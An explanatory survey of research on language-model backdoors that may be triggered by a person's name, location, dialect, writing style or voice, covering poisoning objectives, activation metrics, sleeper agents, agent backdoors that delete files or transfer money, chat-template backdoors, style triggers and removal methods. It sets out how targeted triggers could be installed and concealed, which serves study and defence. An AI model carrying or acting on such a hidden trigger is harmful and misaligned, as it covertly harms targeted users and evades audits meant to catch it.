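# Whether a language model's backdoor can be triggered by a particular person rather than a fixed phrase

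## What a backdoor trigger is and what triggering on a person could mean

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) repeats the classic example from image recognition, a street-sign classifier that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a particular sticker is on it. Research on language models has mostly used similarly concrete triggers, such as a rare word or a fixed sentence.

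The definition also allows the trigger to be something about the person using the model, such as her name, where she lives or how she writes. Whether this works, and whether it can single out one person, depends on what the model can detect in its input and how closely training can link a behaviour to what it detects.

### The trigger as a yes/no function

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small and harmless case. Khilar fine-tuned a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a certain short phrase comes before the question, the model instead agrees with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement is the payload. Someone searching for the phrase by trial and error would have to guess several tokens (the word fragments a model reads) from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand.

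*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines a trigger more generally, as a function V that takes the whole input x and returns 1 if x counts as a trigger and 0 if it does not. The simplest such function checks whether x contains a fixed phrase. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a trigger to the same question about databases in three ways, by putting a rare word in front of it, adding an irrelevant sentence about a film, or rewriting it in biblical English. The biblical version has no single word that a filter could remove, so V has to respond to the style of the whole sentence.

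"The whole input" also covers more than the user's message. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) defines the trigger as a condition on the conversation, the stored memory, the retrieved documents and the software around the model, and includes geographic, linguistic and political context among the possible conditions. Facts about a user can therefore reach a modern assistant from several places without the user typing them.

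Kaneko proves that when the trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples (examples the attacker has altered), a training run that successfully installs the condition is also a method of learning it from examples. An attacker therefore cannot use this route to install a condition that is computationally too hard to learn. For a trigger that stands for a person, this means that her inputs must differ from other people's in some way that a model can learn from samples of both.

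### How training ties the payload to the trigger

Wei and colleagues give the standard training objective, which looks for the parameters that minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\theta_{bd}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big\{(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{clean}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{poison}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x},\theta),y^{t})\big]\Big\}$$

θ stands for the model's parameters and f(x, θ) for its output on input x. The loss L measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and E denotes an average over a set of examples. The average on the left is over clean examples, each with its proper answer y, and keeps the model behaving normally. The average on the right is over poisoned examples, in which the input x̂ carries the trigger and the wanted answer yᵗ contains the payload. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the payload counts relative to normal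 behaviour. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, while at α = 1 the clean examples have no weight, so a model that produced the payload on every input would score perfectly.

The formula doesn't specify the trigger. Training rewards any feature that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, whether or not the attacker intended it. If all the poisoned examples came from one woman and concerned gardening, the backdoor might fire for gardeners in general. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives to the clean set, which are inputs that closely resemble the trigger but don't match it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model to favour one politician when a user showed certain extreme views. With hard negatives in training, the model did not favour the politician in 98.5% of conversations that looked similar but lacked those views,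 compared with 78% without hard negatives.

### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The activation rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. Selectivity is how well the backdoor stays inactive on hard negatives. Lamerton and Roger compute it as one minus the share of hard negatives that activate it.

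Suppose a tester finds that the payload appears on 180 of 200 inputs with the trigger, 10 of 1,000 ordinary inputs and 20 of 100 hard negatives. The activation rate is 90%, the false activation rate on ordinary inputs is 1%, and selectivity is 80%. A fixed-phrase backdoor with these rates would be imprecise, and one meant to target a particular person would be close to useless. If she sends 100 messages in a week to a service where other users send a million in total, the payload appears on about 90 of her messages and about 10,000 of theirs.

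Published false activation rates are therefore worth re-examining. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of zero for a phrase trigger, measured on 100 clean inputs. Zero out of 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That uncertainty hardly matters for an odd string that nobody types by accident, but it would matter a great deal if the trigger were a way of writing.

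### The fixed-phrase case: sleeper agents and 250 documents

The best-known fixed-phrase backdoor comes from the "sleeper agents" experiment, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models of the Claude 2 generation to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic, whose researchers built the models, notes that spotting the flaw in one of its examples takes some knowledge of how attackers exploit databases. Questions unrelated to code got normal answers in either year, so V tested for slightly more than the presence of a phrase. It returned 1 only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and asked for code.

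The experiment became famous because supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor. In adversarial training, trainers provoke bad behaviour to penalise it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately rather than to abandon the payload.

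Later results are less uniform. Zhan and colleagues put a phrase trigger into three coding models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would. Activation rates fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and stayed roughly the same after subsequent reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues trained for safety rather than task performance, so the two findings do not conflict, but a backdoor's persistence clearly varies with the model and the training that follows the poisoning.

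Installing a fixed-phrase backdoor also takes less data than researchers had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger string. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. Anthropic, a partner in the study, left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful payloads. The number of documents needed for a conspicuous string also may not hold for a subtler trigger.

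### Inserted and carried triggers

Most of these attacks use inserted triggers, which someone has to put into the input. Zhan and colleagues imagine an attacker who plants a comment in a code repository that the model will later read. Wei and colleagues imagine one who sends a company a support ticket in the chosen style.

A passive attacker can alter a model's training but cannot change what users later type or say, so the target has to supply the trigger without knowing it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) called backdoors that act on unmodified inputs "semantic backdoors". *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) described a classifier that judged film reviews positive 98% of the time if they mentioned the director Ed Wood. It was as accurate on ordinary reviews as a classifier without the backdoor, and the reviewers who triggered it needed no contact with the attacker.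 *ConfGuard* (2025) divides backdoors in language models into those "triggered by attacker" and those "triggered by user", where the user is also the victim. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses "benign trigger" for any condition that can arise naturally in ordinary conversation.

Personal triggers matter mostly for the passive attacker. Someone who can write into the prompt is usually better off with an odd string, which almost never occurs by chance and can be tried again if it fails. An odd string is also easier to train. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a fixed-trigger backdoor reached an activation rate near 100% with fewer than 1,000 examples, while the backdoor that depended on a user's views ended up at around 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute its slow installation to the more complex payload, but the trigger differed too, so the comparison does not separate the two explanations.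 The main remaining reason to insert a subtler trigger is concealment, which is why Wei and colleagues chose style.

A passive attacker needs a feature that the target includes unprompted in most of her messages and that few other people include in theirs. Facts about the target herself are the obvious candidates. Krčo and colleagues stress that with such a trigger, a defence that looks for foreign material in the input will find none, because the message contains only what the target meant to send.

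### One message, five possible triggers

Ines Calder, an invented user who lives in Dundee, writes to an assistant: "landlord wants the wee back room cleared by friday which is outwith the lease.. can you write him something firm? rents here should have been capped years ago". The system prompt, the text the operator places before the conversation, gives her name and city. A backdoor that fires on this message "because it is hers" could be responding to any of five things.

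**Her stated name.** The model only has to detect two words in the system prompt. This is still a phrase trigger, but the attacker doesn't have to insert the phrase. It fails if the operator doesn't pass on a name, and it misfires on any other Ines Calder and possibly on text about her. The Ed Wood backdoor responded to a name no matter who had written the review, but a backdoor aimed at a user must respond to the name only where it identifies the user.

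**Her location.** The trigger could be the word "Dundee" or an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Huang and colleagues installed backdoors on town names and on a block of IP addresses, with activation rates near 100% and no false activations in their tests. The addresses in a block differ, so the model must recognise the numerical pattern they share. Either trigger would also activate the backdoor for many people in Dundee other than Ines.

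The trigger could also be **her dialect or views**. "Wee" and "outwith" suggest that she is Scottish, and the last sentence suggests an opinion about rent control, but she states neither outright. The model would have to infer the trait from scattered evidence, and her next message would contain different evidence or none. Traits like these define groups, and an attacker may choose one for that reason. *BadLingual* (2025), for example, uses the language a person writes in as the trigger to target speakers of that language.

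**Her writing style.** Style can mean a manner that anyone could adopt, such as legal prose, and all six styles that Wei and colleagues test are of this kind. For Ines it would have to mean her own habits, such as using no capitals, typing two dots for a pause, and putting a request between two complaints. Detecting those habits is a form of authorship attribution, which means identifying a text's writer from the text itself. Current models are surprisingly good at this. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55.5% of a set of peer reviews. But a model's ability to name Ines when asked would not mean that it has a behaviour her writing triggers.

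The trigger could be Ines's voice. She would have to speak, and the compromised model would have to receive the recording itself, since a transcript keeps her words but not their sound. Krčo and colleagues have built such a backdoor in speech models.

An attacker could also combine conditions, so that V returns 1 only for a Scottish writer in Dundee who complains about rent. With each added condition, fewer other people match by accident, but the backdoor also misses Ines more often. If three conditions each appear independently in 80% of her messages, all three appear in about 51%.

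### Looking inside the model

An activation rate doesn't show which of these features a backdoor responds to. If a backdoor activates on most of Ines's messages, it might be responding to her punctuation or to mentions of her landlord. Careful test inputs can separate some of these possibilities. For others, researchers examine the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

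A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether Ines wrote the text. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls such probes surprisingly effective, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cautions that they detect correlations, not causes, so the backdoor may not use the information a probe finds. When Anthropic examined the sleeper agents this way, the activations clearly separated 2023 from 2024 for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions. The models seemed to represent whether they were about to produce the payload, not just the year in the prompt.

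Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to test what causes an output. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran a backdoored model on a fake trigger, replaced one component's activations with those from runs on the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the payload became.

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that individual features will match something a person can name, such as Scottish usage. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several sparse autoencoder designs on backdoored models. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features are only candidates until an intervention such as patching confirms that they affect what the model does.

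## Names, usernames and other stated facts about the user as triggers

If a backdoor is trained to activate on the name "Ines Calder" in the system prompt, the name is technically an ordinary phrase trigger, supplied by the operator's software. If the prompt instead gives only her username or nickname, or describes her as a tenant in Dundee who is in dispute with her landlord, the backdoor activates only if the model learned something broader than that string. Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly with triggers other than users' names.

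### "Bob" and the quirky language models

The best-known experiment with a name is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They used eight base models and twelve sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The errors were meant to be fairly plausible. When "Bob" appeared, for example, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, or treat the most populous city in a region as its capital.

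Mallen and colleagues tested whether a model still represents the right answer while it gives Bob's wrong one. They trained linear probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts, then applied them to hard questions in Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method averaged 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the method recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when it didn't also have to generalize from easy to hard questions.

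The knowledge was easiest to read in the middle layers. In later layers, some probes' predictions matched the model's wrong output instead. The name therefore seems to have changed how the model used its knowledge while leaving much of that knowledge in place. An anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions could also tell Bob's prompts from Alice's, with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

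Bob isn't the user in this set-up, which weakens it as a model of a backdoor aimed at a user. In several question sets, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* a city is the capital, so a model that gives Bob's mistaken view has arguably answered the question. In others, the name is just a label beside the question. The training didn't require the models to distinguish between prompts from Bob and prompts about him.

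*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on recurrent networks, which process text differently from the transformers behind most language models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a more informative follow-up in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They suspected that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name itself, because with one name per condition a detector can succeed by detecting that "Alice" is absent. They replaced the pair with sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" names and tested the detectors on names not used in training. In their comparison on one model, detection became harder, or at least no easier, on all but one question set. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and none worked across all models and tasks.

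The fine-tuning is more relevant to the question of names than the detectors are. The models had seen all 32 names in training, and nothing sets the Bob-like names apart from the rest, so the models must have memorised a list. An attacker could presumably train a model to memorise Ines's full name, username and nickname in the same way, but the model would still miss any other name she used.

### Facts in an agent's system prompt

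Huang and colleagues come closer to Ines's case because they put some triggers where an operator would put facts about a user. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent, which carries out tasks by calling tools such as email or banking software. Every system prompt gave the user's name, location and IP address. For a location trigger, they changed the town to Reykjavik, Miaoli or Montebello and kept everything else harmless. For an IP address trigger, they picked an address from a block of about 65,000. For the remaining triggers, they left the system prompt alone and rewrote the user's request in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, or in a formal, bureaucratic style. The payloads were actions such as deleting a file, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

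The near-perfect results for towns and addresses also held for languages and the formal register, though individual runs varied somewhat. When the researchers updated all of the model's weights, the backdoors activated 90% to 100% of the time with no false activations, mostly on 16 to 40 tasks per model. With LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, the address trigger was sometimes less reliable. One such backdoor had an activation rate of 88% and a false activation rate of 18%, and another activated only 35% of the time until the researchers trained it more aggressively. This may be because the model had to learn a numerical pattern instead of a fixed word.

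Six of the LoRA configurations had perfect activation rates but completed at most 8% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 50% to 69% for the original model. Nobody would keep using an agent that fails this often, so the activation rate alone can make a backdoor look more practical than it is.

In every run the user was Emma Johnson, an invented employee, and Huang and colleagues did not try her name as a trigger. The name appears in the same template as the town, so there is little reason to think that a two-word name there would be harder to learn than "Reykjavik". A proper test would need hard negatives in which the name appears in another role, such as an email *from* Emma Johnson that the agent reads for a different user.

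### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

Huang and colleagues also tried to measure recognition separately from action. In their poisoned examples, the agent announces that it has detected a trigger before carrying out the payload. Each kind of trigger has its own announcement, so all the towns share one and all the languages share another. Counting both announcements and actions gives a recognition rate alongside the activation rate.

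They then trained some agents to acknowledge the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the user's task. In all three models for which they report the comparison, recognition stayed at 100% while the harmful action almost disappeared. This evidence is limited because the training explicitly taught the agents to keep acknowledging the trigger, and a real attacker would have no reason to build in an acknowledgement. The result still shows that a model can stop acting on a fact about the user while continuing to treat that fact as special.

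The main purpose of the study was removal. A defender who doesn't know the hidden trigger can't train against it directly. One proposed remedy is to install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train that one away and hope the hidden one goes with it. Huang and colleagues tried this on 115 pairs of backdoors, always with different triggers and payloads. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of them, with these effects on the original:

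| Fate of the original backdoor after the second was installed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the trigger still gets the announcement, but not the original payload | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Partly survived | 10 |

Rerouting was unusual in that the old trigger set off the *new* payload at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted pairs. This happened in 6 of the 10 pairs with triggers of the same kind, such as two towns, and in 2 of the 9 pairs with triggers of different kinds. In the same-kind pairs, the original payload never fully persisted.

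A defender who suspects that a hidden trigger is a stated fact about the user might therefore choose a second trigger of the same kind, but a backdoor without announcements might behave differently. Triggers of the same kind also shared an announcement, and Huang and colleagues think the second backdoor overwrote the link between the announcement and the action.

Training the second backdoor away then removed most of what was left of the original. The original's activation rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when that training had the agent complete the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it had the agent acknowledge the trigger and refuse.

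Attackers can make removal harder by installing several backdoors together. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four at once, adding another backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or about 36%. Even then, training against one known trigger removed 52 of 60 other backdoors, although training against the IP-address backdoor was least effective at removing the rest. The source of the poisoned examples also mattered. When the researchers rebuilt five surviving backdoors with examples written by a different model, the backdoors installed equally well, but the same later training removed four of them. The 56% figure could therefore be quite different for an attacker who writes better examples.

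The researchers also looked for traces of the backdoor inside a model that transferred money when the user connected from the chosen block of addresses. They used the J-lens, a method that estimates which output words each layer's activations promote. Before the backdoor's removal, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After removal, the model answered normally and ordinary words led in the final layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the ten most strongly promoted.

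Huang and colleagues read this as lingering awareness of the trigger. But in their own comparison, trigger-related words were also prominent in the backdoored model for a harmless address, until the last layer produced the normal answer. The traces may therefore partly reflect a learned habit of checking addresses, and they come from a single illustrated example.

### Nicknames and near matches

This evidence doesn't show what happens when the stated fact changes form. The best evidence on near matches comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), which concerns citations. Lelle trained a small classifier to flag malicious prompts, with a backdoor that let them through if they began with a reference to a particular RFC, a numbered internet standard. In the most heavily poisoned version, the backdoor still activated every time when Lelle changed the capitals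 or spacing. References to other RFCs activated it 96% of the time, but references to other organisations' standards, in the same format, did so only 17% of the time. The model had learned to react to the token "RFC" and mostly not to technical standards in general.

The choice of token was not predictable. A different base model given the same trigger activated on about 90% of prompts that began with "per", the first word of the phrase, whatever followed. With a longer trigger made of common words, the backdoor still activated after some rewording but was sensitive to capitalization.

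If names behave like this, a backdoor trained on "Ines Calder" might well activate on "ines calder" or "InesCalder". It might also respond to "Calder" alone and activate for her brother, or respond to the words that introduce the name field and activate for everyone. A nickname that shares no token with her name would be like the other organisations' standards. Lelle's models were small and the task was narrow, so these possibilities are worth testing but are not predictions.

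Activating for other users is the more general problem. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how far a behaviour trained under one system prompt spreads to others. If B(s′; s) is how often a behaviour trained under prompt s appears under prompt s′, they define its narrowness as

$$\Delta(s)=B(s;s)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s'\in S}B(s';s)$$

where S is the set of other test prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour. A well-targeted backdoor has a large Δ. In one case they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others, a Δ of only 16.6 percentage points.

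Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt moved the model further from its default assistant character. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt that differs from other users' prompts only in the user's name presumably leaves the model very close to that default, so the behaviour would likely leak to other users.

But these models were trained under a single prompt, with no clean examples to confine the behaviour to that prompt. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers under its default prompt, goblin mentions under other prompts fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. The same penalty reduced false activations for four types of backdoor trigger. For a backdoor triggered by Ines's name, clean examples with other users' names could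 reduce false activations more directly.

Where the string appears may matter as well. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compared nine triggers by training a separate model on each. Phrases that looked like part of a formatted prompt activated the backdoor 94% to 95% of the time, and the payload appeared on 0% to 18% of inputs without the trigger. For short medical phrases, the payload appeared on 28% to 29% of inputs without the trigger, close to the 32% for a model trained to produce the payload with no trigger. The paper does not settle why. A name in a fixed field of the system prompt looks more like the formatted phrases than a name in the middle of a message does, so the same name might be a more selective trigger in the system prompt.

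### Job titles and descriptions

A stated fact can act as a trigger even when its wording varies. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a backdoor that gives political answers a left-wing slant only if the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks for a position on policy. Users can phrase that claim in many ways, so the model has to understand it. The training data contained about as many hard negatives as triggered examples. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the threat as a model that reveals its slant only to people who are worth persuading and unlikely to expose it.

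To see how the model responded to partial matches, they compared its activations with those of a clean model trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts. On prompts with the full trigger, the mismatch was 7.0 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts. On hard negatives it was 3.7, and this gap was the smallest among their eight backdoored models. Prompts that merely discussed education policy also stood out. The model therefore seems to react internally to parts of the description even when the full condition isn't met. A backdoor built on "tenant, Dundee, dispute with landlord" would probably do the same, and its selectivity would depend on how well training suppressed the payload for people who match only two of the three.

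In that experiment the attacker still had to show the model examples of the condition. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors that need no such examples. An inductive backdoor activates on a condition that never appeared in training, because the model infers both the condition and the behaviour from a pattern. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a model was trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the later films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. The training data contained neither that year nor those goals, so the model connected them using what it had already learned about the films.

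A model could connect a name and a description in the same way. A backdoor trained on a famous politician's name might activate on a list of the offices she has held, or the reverse. Ines is a harder target because a model that has never read about her has no knowledge linking "Ines Calder" to a tenant in Dundee. The attacker would have to teach it the link, for instance by including facts about her in the training data. On this reasoning, a backdoor that recognises a person under any description is most plausible for public figures and for private people with a lot of public writing. No experiment covered here has tested this on users.

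The nearest evidence is about the character a model adopts, not the user it is talking to. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models biographical facts about one of fifteen people and measured whether their internal representations moved towards historically held positions. In one comparison, the effect was 0.88 with facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts drawn at random from the other fourteen and 0.33 with Wikipedia text, so most of it didn't depend on whose biography the model had read. In another comparison, only the matching facts had a positive effect. Models can therefore sometimes pick out a particular person from a set of facts, but much of a description's effect may come from its being a biography, whoever it is about.

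### Passwords and plain rules

Behaviour that depends on who the user is can be legitimate. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use backdoor training for access control. When the system prompt contains a certain token, the model gives medical answers reserved for authorised users. Without the token, it gives a disclaimer or a referral. They also cite earlier systems that unlock a model's knowledge or abilities with a secret key. These systems work like passwords. The model responds to the token regardless of the user's name or manner, so anyone a doctor gives it to gets the same access.

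Software around a model can also make the model's behaviour depend on a name, without any learned trigger. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, left the models' weights unchanged and altered the chat template, a small program that comes with many downloadable models and formats each conversation before the model reads it. The altered template searched the user's latest message for a phrase, ignoring capitals, and added hidden instructions if it found the phrase. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and did not measurably change when it was absent.

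A rule in the chat template or the operator's software could search for a name as easily as for a fixed phrase. If an assistant gives bad advice only to one user, Ines, an investigator should first run the same weights with a clean template and without that software. If the bad advice continues, the trigger is probably in the weights, and the investigator should next try a prompt that describes Ines without naming her.

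## Style, tone, topic and context as triggers

A model can recognize a name or a town by matching a string in the input. Anger, legal phrasing and political topics have no fixed string, but researchers have trained backdoors that respond to each of them. A backdoor triggered by a particular person's writing style would also have to detect a pattern with no fixed string.

### How a trigger can be spread over a whole text

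Suppose that a certain manner of writing has 100 small habits, such as opening with a subordinate clause or preferring "shall" to "will". Each habit appears in 60% of texts written in that manner and in 40% of other texts, independently of the rest. A backdoor that responded to one habit would be nearly useless. A backdoor that counts habits, and activates when more than half of them are present, improves with the number it can count:

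| Habits counted | Activation rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 100 | 97% | 2% |

If some habits are more telling than others, the best rule gives each one a weight and adds up the weights:

$$s(x)=\sum_i \log\frac{P(f_i\mid\text{target style})}{P(f_i\mid\text{other text})}$$

Here fᵢ records whether habit i is present in the text x, and the backdoor activates when the score s(x) passes a threshold. Deleting any one word barely changes the score, so no single word is the trigger. Training a language model on texts with and without the style rewards anything that approximates this rule, even though nobody programs it in. Real habits overlap, so 100 of them provide less evidence of the style than 100 independent habits would. A short message also provides less evidence than a long one.

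### The early style backdoors

The first well-known trigger of this kind was a sentence structure. In *Hidden Killer* (2021), Qi, Li and colleagues rewrote sentences to fit one grammatical template, such as a subordinate clause, a comma, then the subject and verb. Any words could fill the template. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, published the same year, an overlapping team used a writing style as the trigger and reported activation rates that could exceed 90%. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022), Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested three styles on five model architectures and wrote that their trigger barely depended on common words or phrases.

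The targets were classifiers, which label text but don't generate it. Du, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor NLP Models via AI-Generated Text*, later repeated both kinds of attack on two classifiers and four datasets. Activation rates ranged from 92% to 100% for the sentence template and from 88% to 100% for style transfer.

Some of that success may have come from rewriting that damaged the text's meaning. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) gives the example of a film review that calls its subject a "routine, harmless diversion and little else". Rewritten to fit a template, it became "If it's routine, it's not there." Seven readers judged about 20 such rewrites, and their majority vote on sentiment matched the label for only 18% of them, compared with 93% for untouched reviews. If a negative review no longer reads as negative, a classifier may label it positive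 because the sentence is garbled rather than because of the backdoor.

### Six styles in generative models

Language models now do the rewriting, and they preserve meaning much better than earlier methods did. For their BadStyle method, Wei and colleagues had Llama 3.1 rewrite ordinary requests in six styles: biblical, Shakespearean, poetic, legal, informal and "structure", which sets a request out as a series of steps. The payload was a line promoting a website, added to an otherwise normal answer.

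They fine-tuned four generative models on general-purpose instructions, then tested them on 200 customer-support tickets, a kind of text that the poisoned training data did not include. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Trigger | Activation rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 97–100% | 1–2.5% |
| Shakespearean | 94–98.5% | 0.5–3.5% |
| Poetic | 93.5–100% | 3–17% |
| Informal | 81.5–92% | 2–9.5% |
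| Structure | 86.5–100% | 2.5–36.5% |
| Legal | 88–97.5% | 11–73.5% |
| Rare word, for comparison | 86.5–100% | 1–6.5% |
| Fixed sentence, for comparison | 89.5–99.5% | 0–36.5% |

The biblical style triggered the backdoor about as reliably as a rare word. The legal style also worked most of the time, but on Llama 3.1 the payload appeared on 73.5% of unmodified support tickets as well. On general instructions, the same model's false activation rate was 13%. Support tickets tend to be formal and polite, so the model may have treated ordinary business English as legal prose. The structure style had a similar problem on another model, perhaps because many customers describe a fault step by step.

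A backdoor's false activation rate depends partly on what other users write. An attacker who tests a style against one kind of text can get a very different rate once the model is in use. This would matter even more for a personal style, because the attacker would need to know how the target's writing differs from that of other people who use the same service.

Styles were also harder to install than words. With the standard training objective, the rare word reached an activation rate of 98.5% on Llama 3.1, while the biblical style reached 50.5%, the Shakespearean 11% and the legal 2%. Wei and colleagues then added terms to the objective that directly reward the payload on styled inputs and penalise it on clean ones. This raised the activation rates for the three styles to 96%, 94% and 63%. For the legal style, the false activation rate on the same kind of instructions also rose, from 1%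 to 13%, so the added terms may have caused some of the false activations.

The full study covers seven models, but DeepSeek-32B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received no poisoned training. Instead, the researchers put the trigger rule into a hidden system prompt, which tests whether a model can recognise a style when instructed to. On support tickets, the biblical style activated the rule about 90% of the time in both GPT models, while the Shakespearean style activated it 88.5% of the time in GPT-4 but only 3% in GPT-3.5. The researchers tested Phi-4 both ways. With a hidden prompt, no style exceeded 41%, but after fine-tuning, all six reached at least 81.5%. Training can evidently tie a payload to a style that the same model responds to unreliably when it is only given instructions.

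### Did the models just learn a list of words?

Biblical English has its own vocabulary. A model that had learned a long list of its words as the trigger, such as "betwixt", "unto" and "shall", would score well in the table above without representing style in any broader sense.

Wei and colleagues' test with ONION, a filter that looks for out-of-place words, doesn't rule out that the backdoor depends on particular words. ONION deletes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes more predictable without it. It flagged about 80% of messages with the rare-word trigger, around 2% of clean messages and none of the biblical ones. But "betwixt" is not out of place in a sentence full of archaic English, so ONION may not flag it even if the backdoor depends on it heavily. The false activation rates are also some evidence for the objection, since the two archaic styles have the lowest rates.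 "Structure" is not a clear exception, because rewrites in that style often contain "first", "then" and "finally".

The experiments by You and Lowd are a better test. To avoid vocabulary tied to a particular kind of writing, they used single attributes as triggers instead of whole styles, and had a language model rewrite film reviews to show one attribute at a time. They then trained a sentiment classifier to call negative reviews positive when the attribute was present. They also asked the seven readers to pick out suspicious texts from a mixture of altered and unaltered reviews, with 20 examples of each trigger.

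| Trigger | Activation rate | Altered reviews that readers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 64% |
| Old-fashioned diction | 99.7% | 45% |
| Informal language and internet slang | 97.3% | 64% |
| Conversational, engaging tone | 83.3% | 76% |
| Paraphrase with no style requested | 10.9% | 94% |

Old-fashioned diction and slang are matters of vocabulary, so they are weak evidence that a backdoor can respond to more than particular words. Choppy sentences are better evidence, because any words can appear in a short sentence. A list of words is unlikely to explain the 99.8% result, although the classifier may only have responded to the number of full stops. The low rate for plain paraphrases also shows that a rewrite by a language model was not enough to activate a backdoor in this setting.

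This was still a small classifier with two possible answers. You and Lowd checked that it remained accurate on ordinary reviews, but testing selectivity would require reviews by people who happen to write in short sentences.

In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the objection in generative models. They rewrote requests in four emotional styles, defined by whether the emotion is positive or negative and how intense it is. Hostile requests are negative and intense, cold ones are negative and subdued, and humble ones are positive and subdued. The researchers used a similarity score to help choose rewrites that kept the original task. With about 1% of the training examples poisoned, the backdoor activated more than 99% of the time on instructions in four models with around seven billion parameters.

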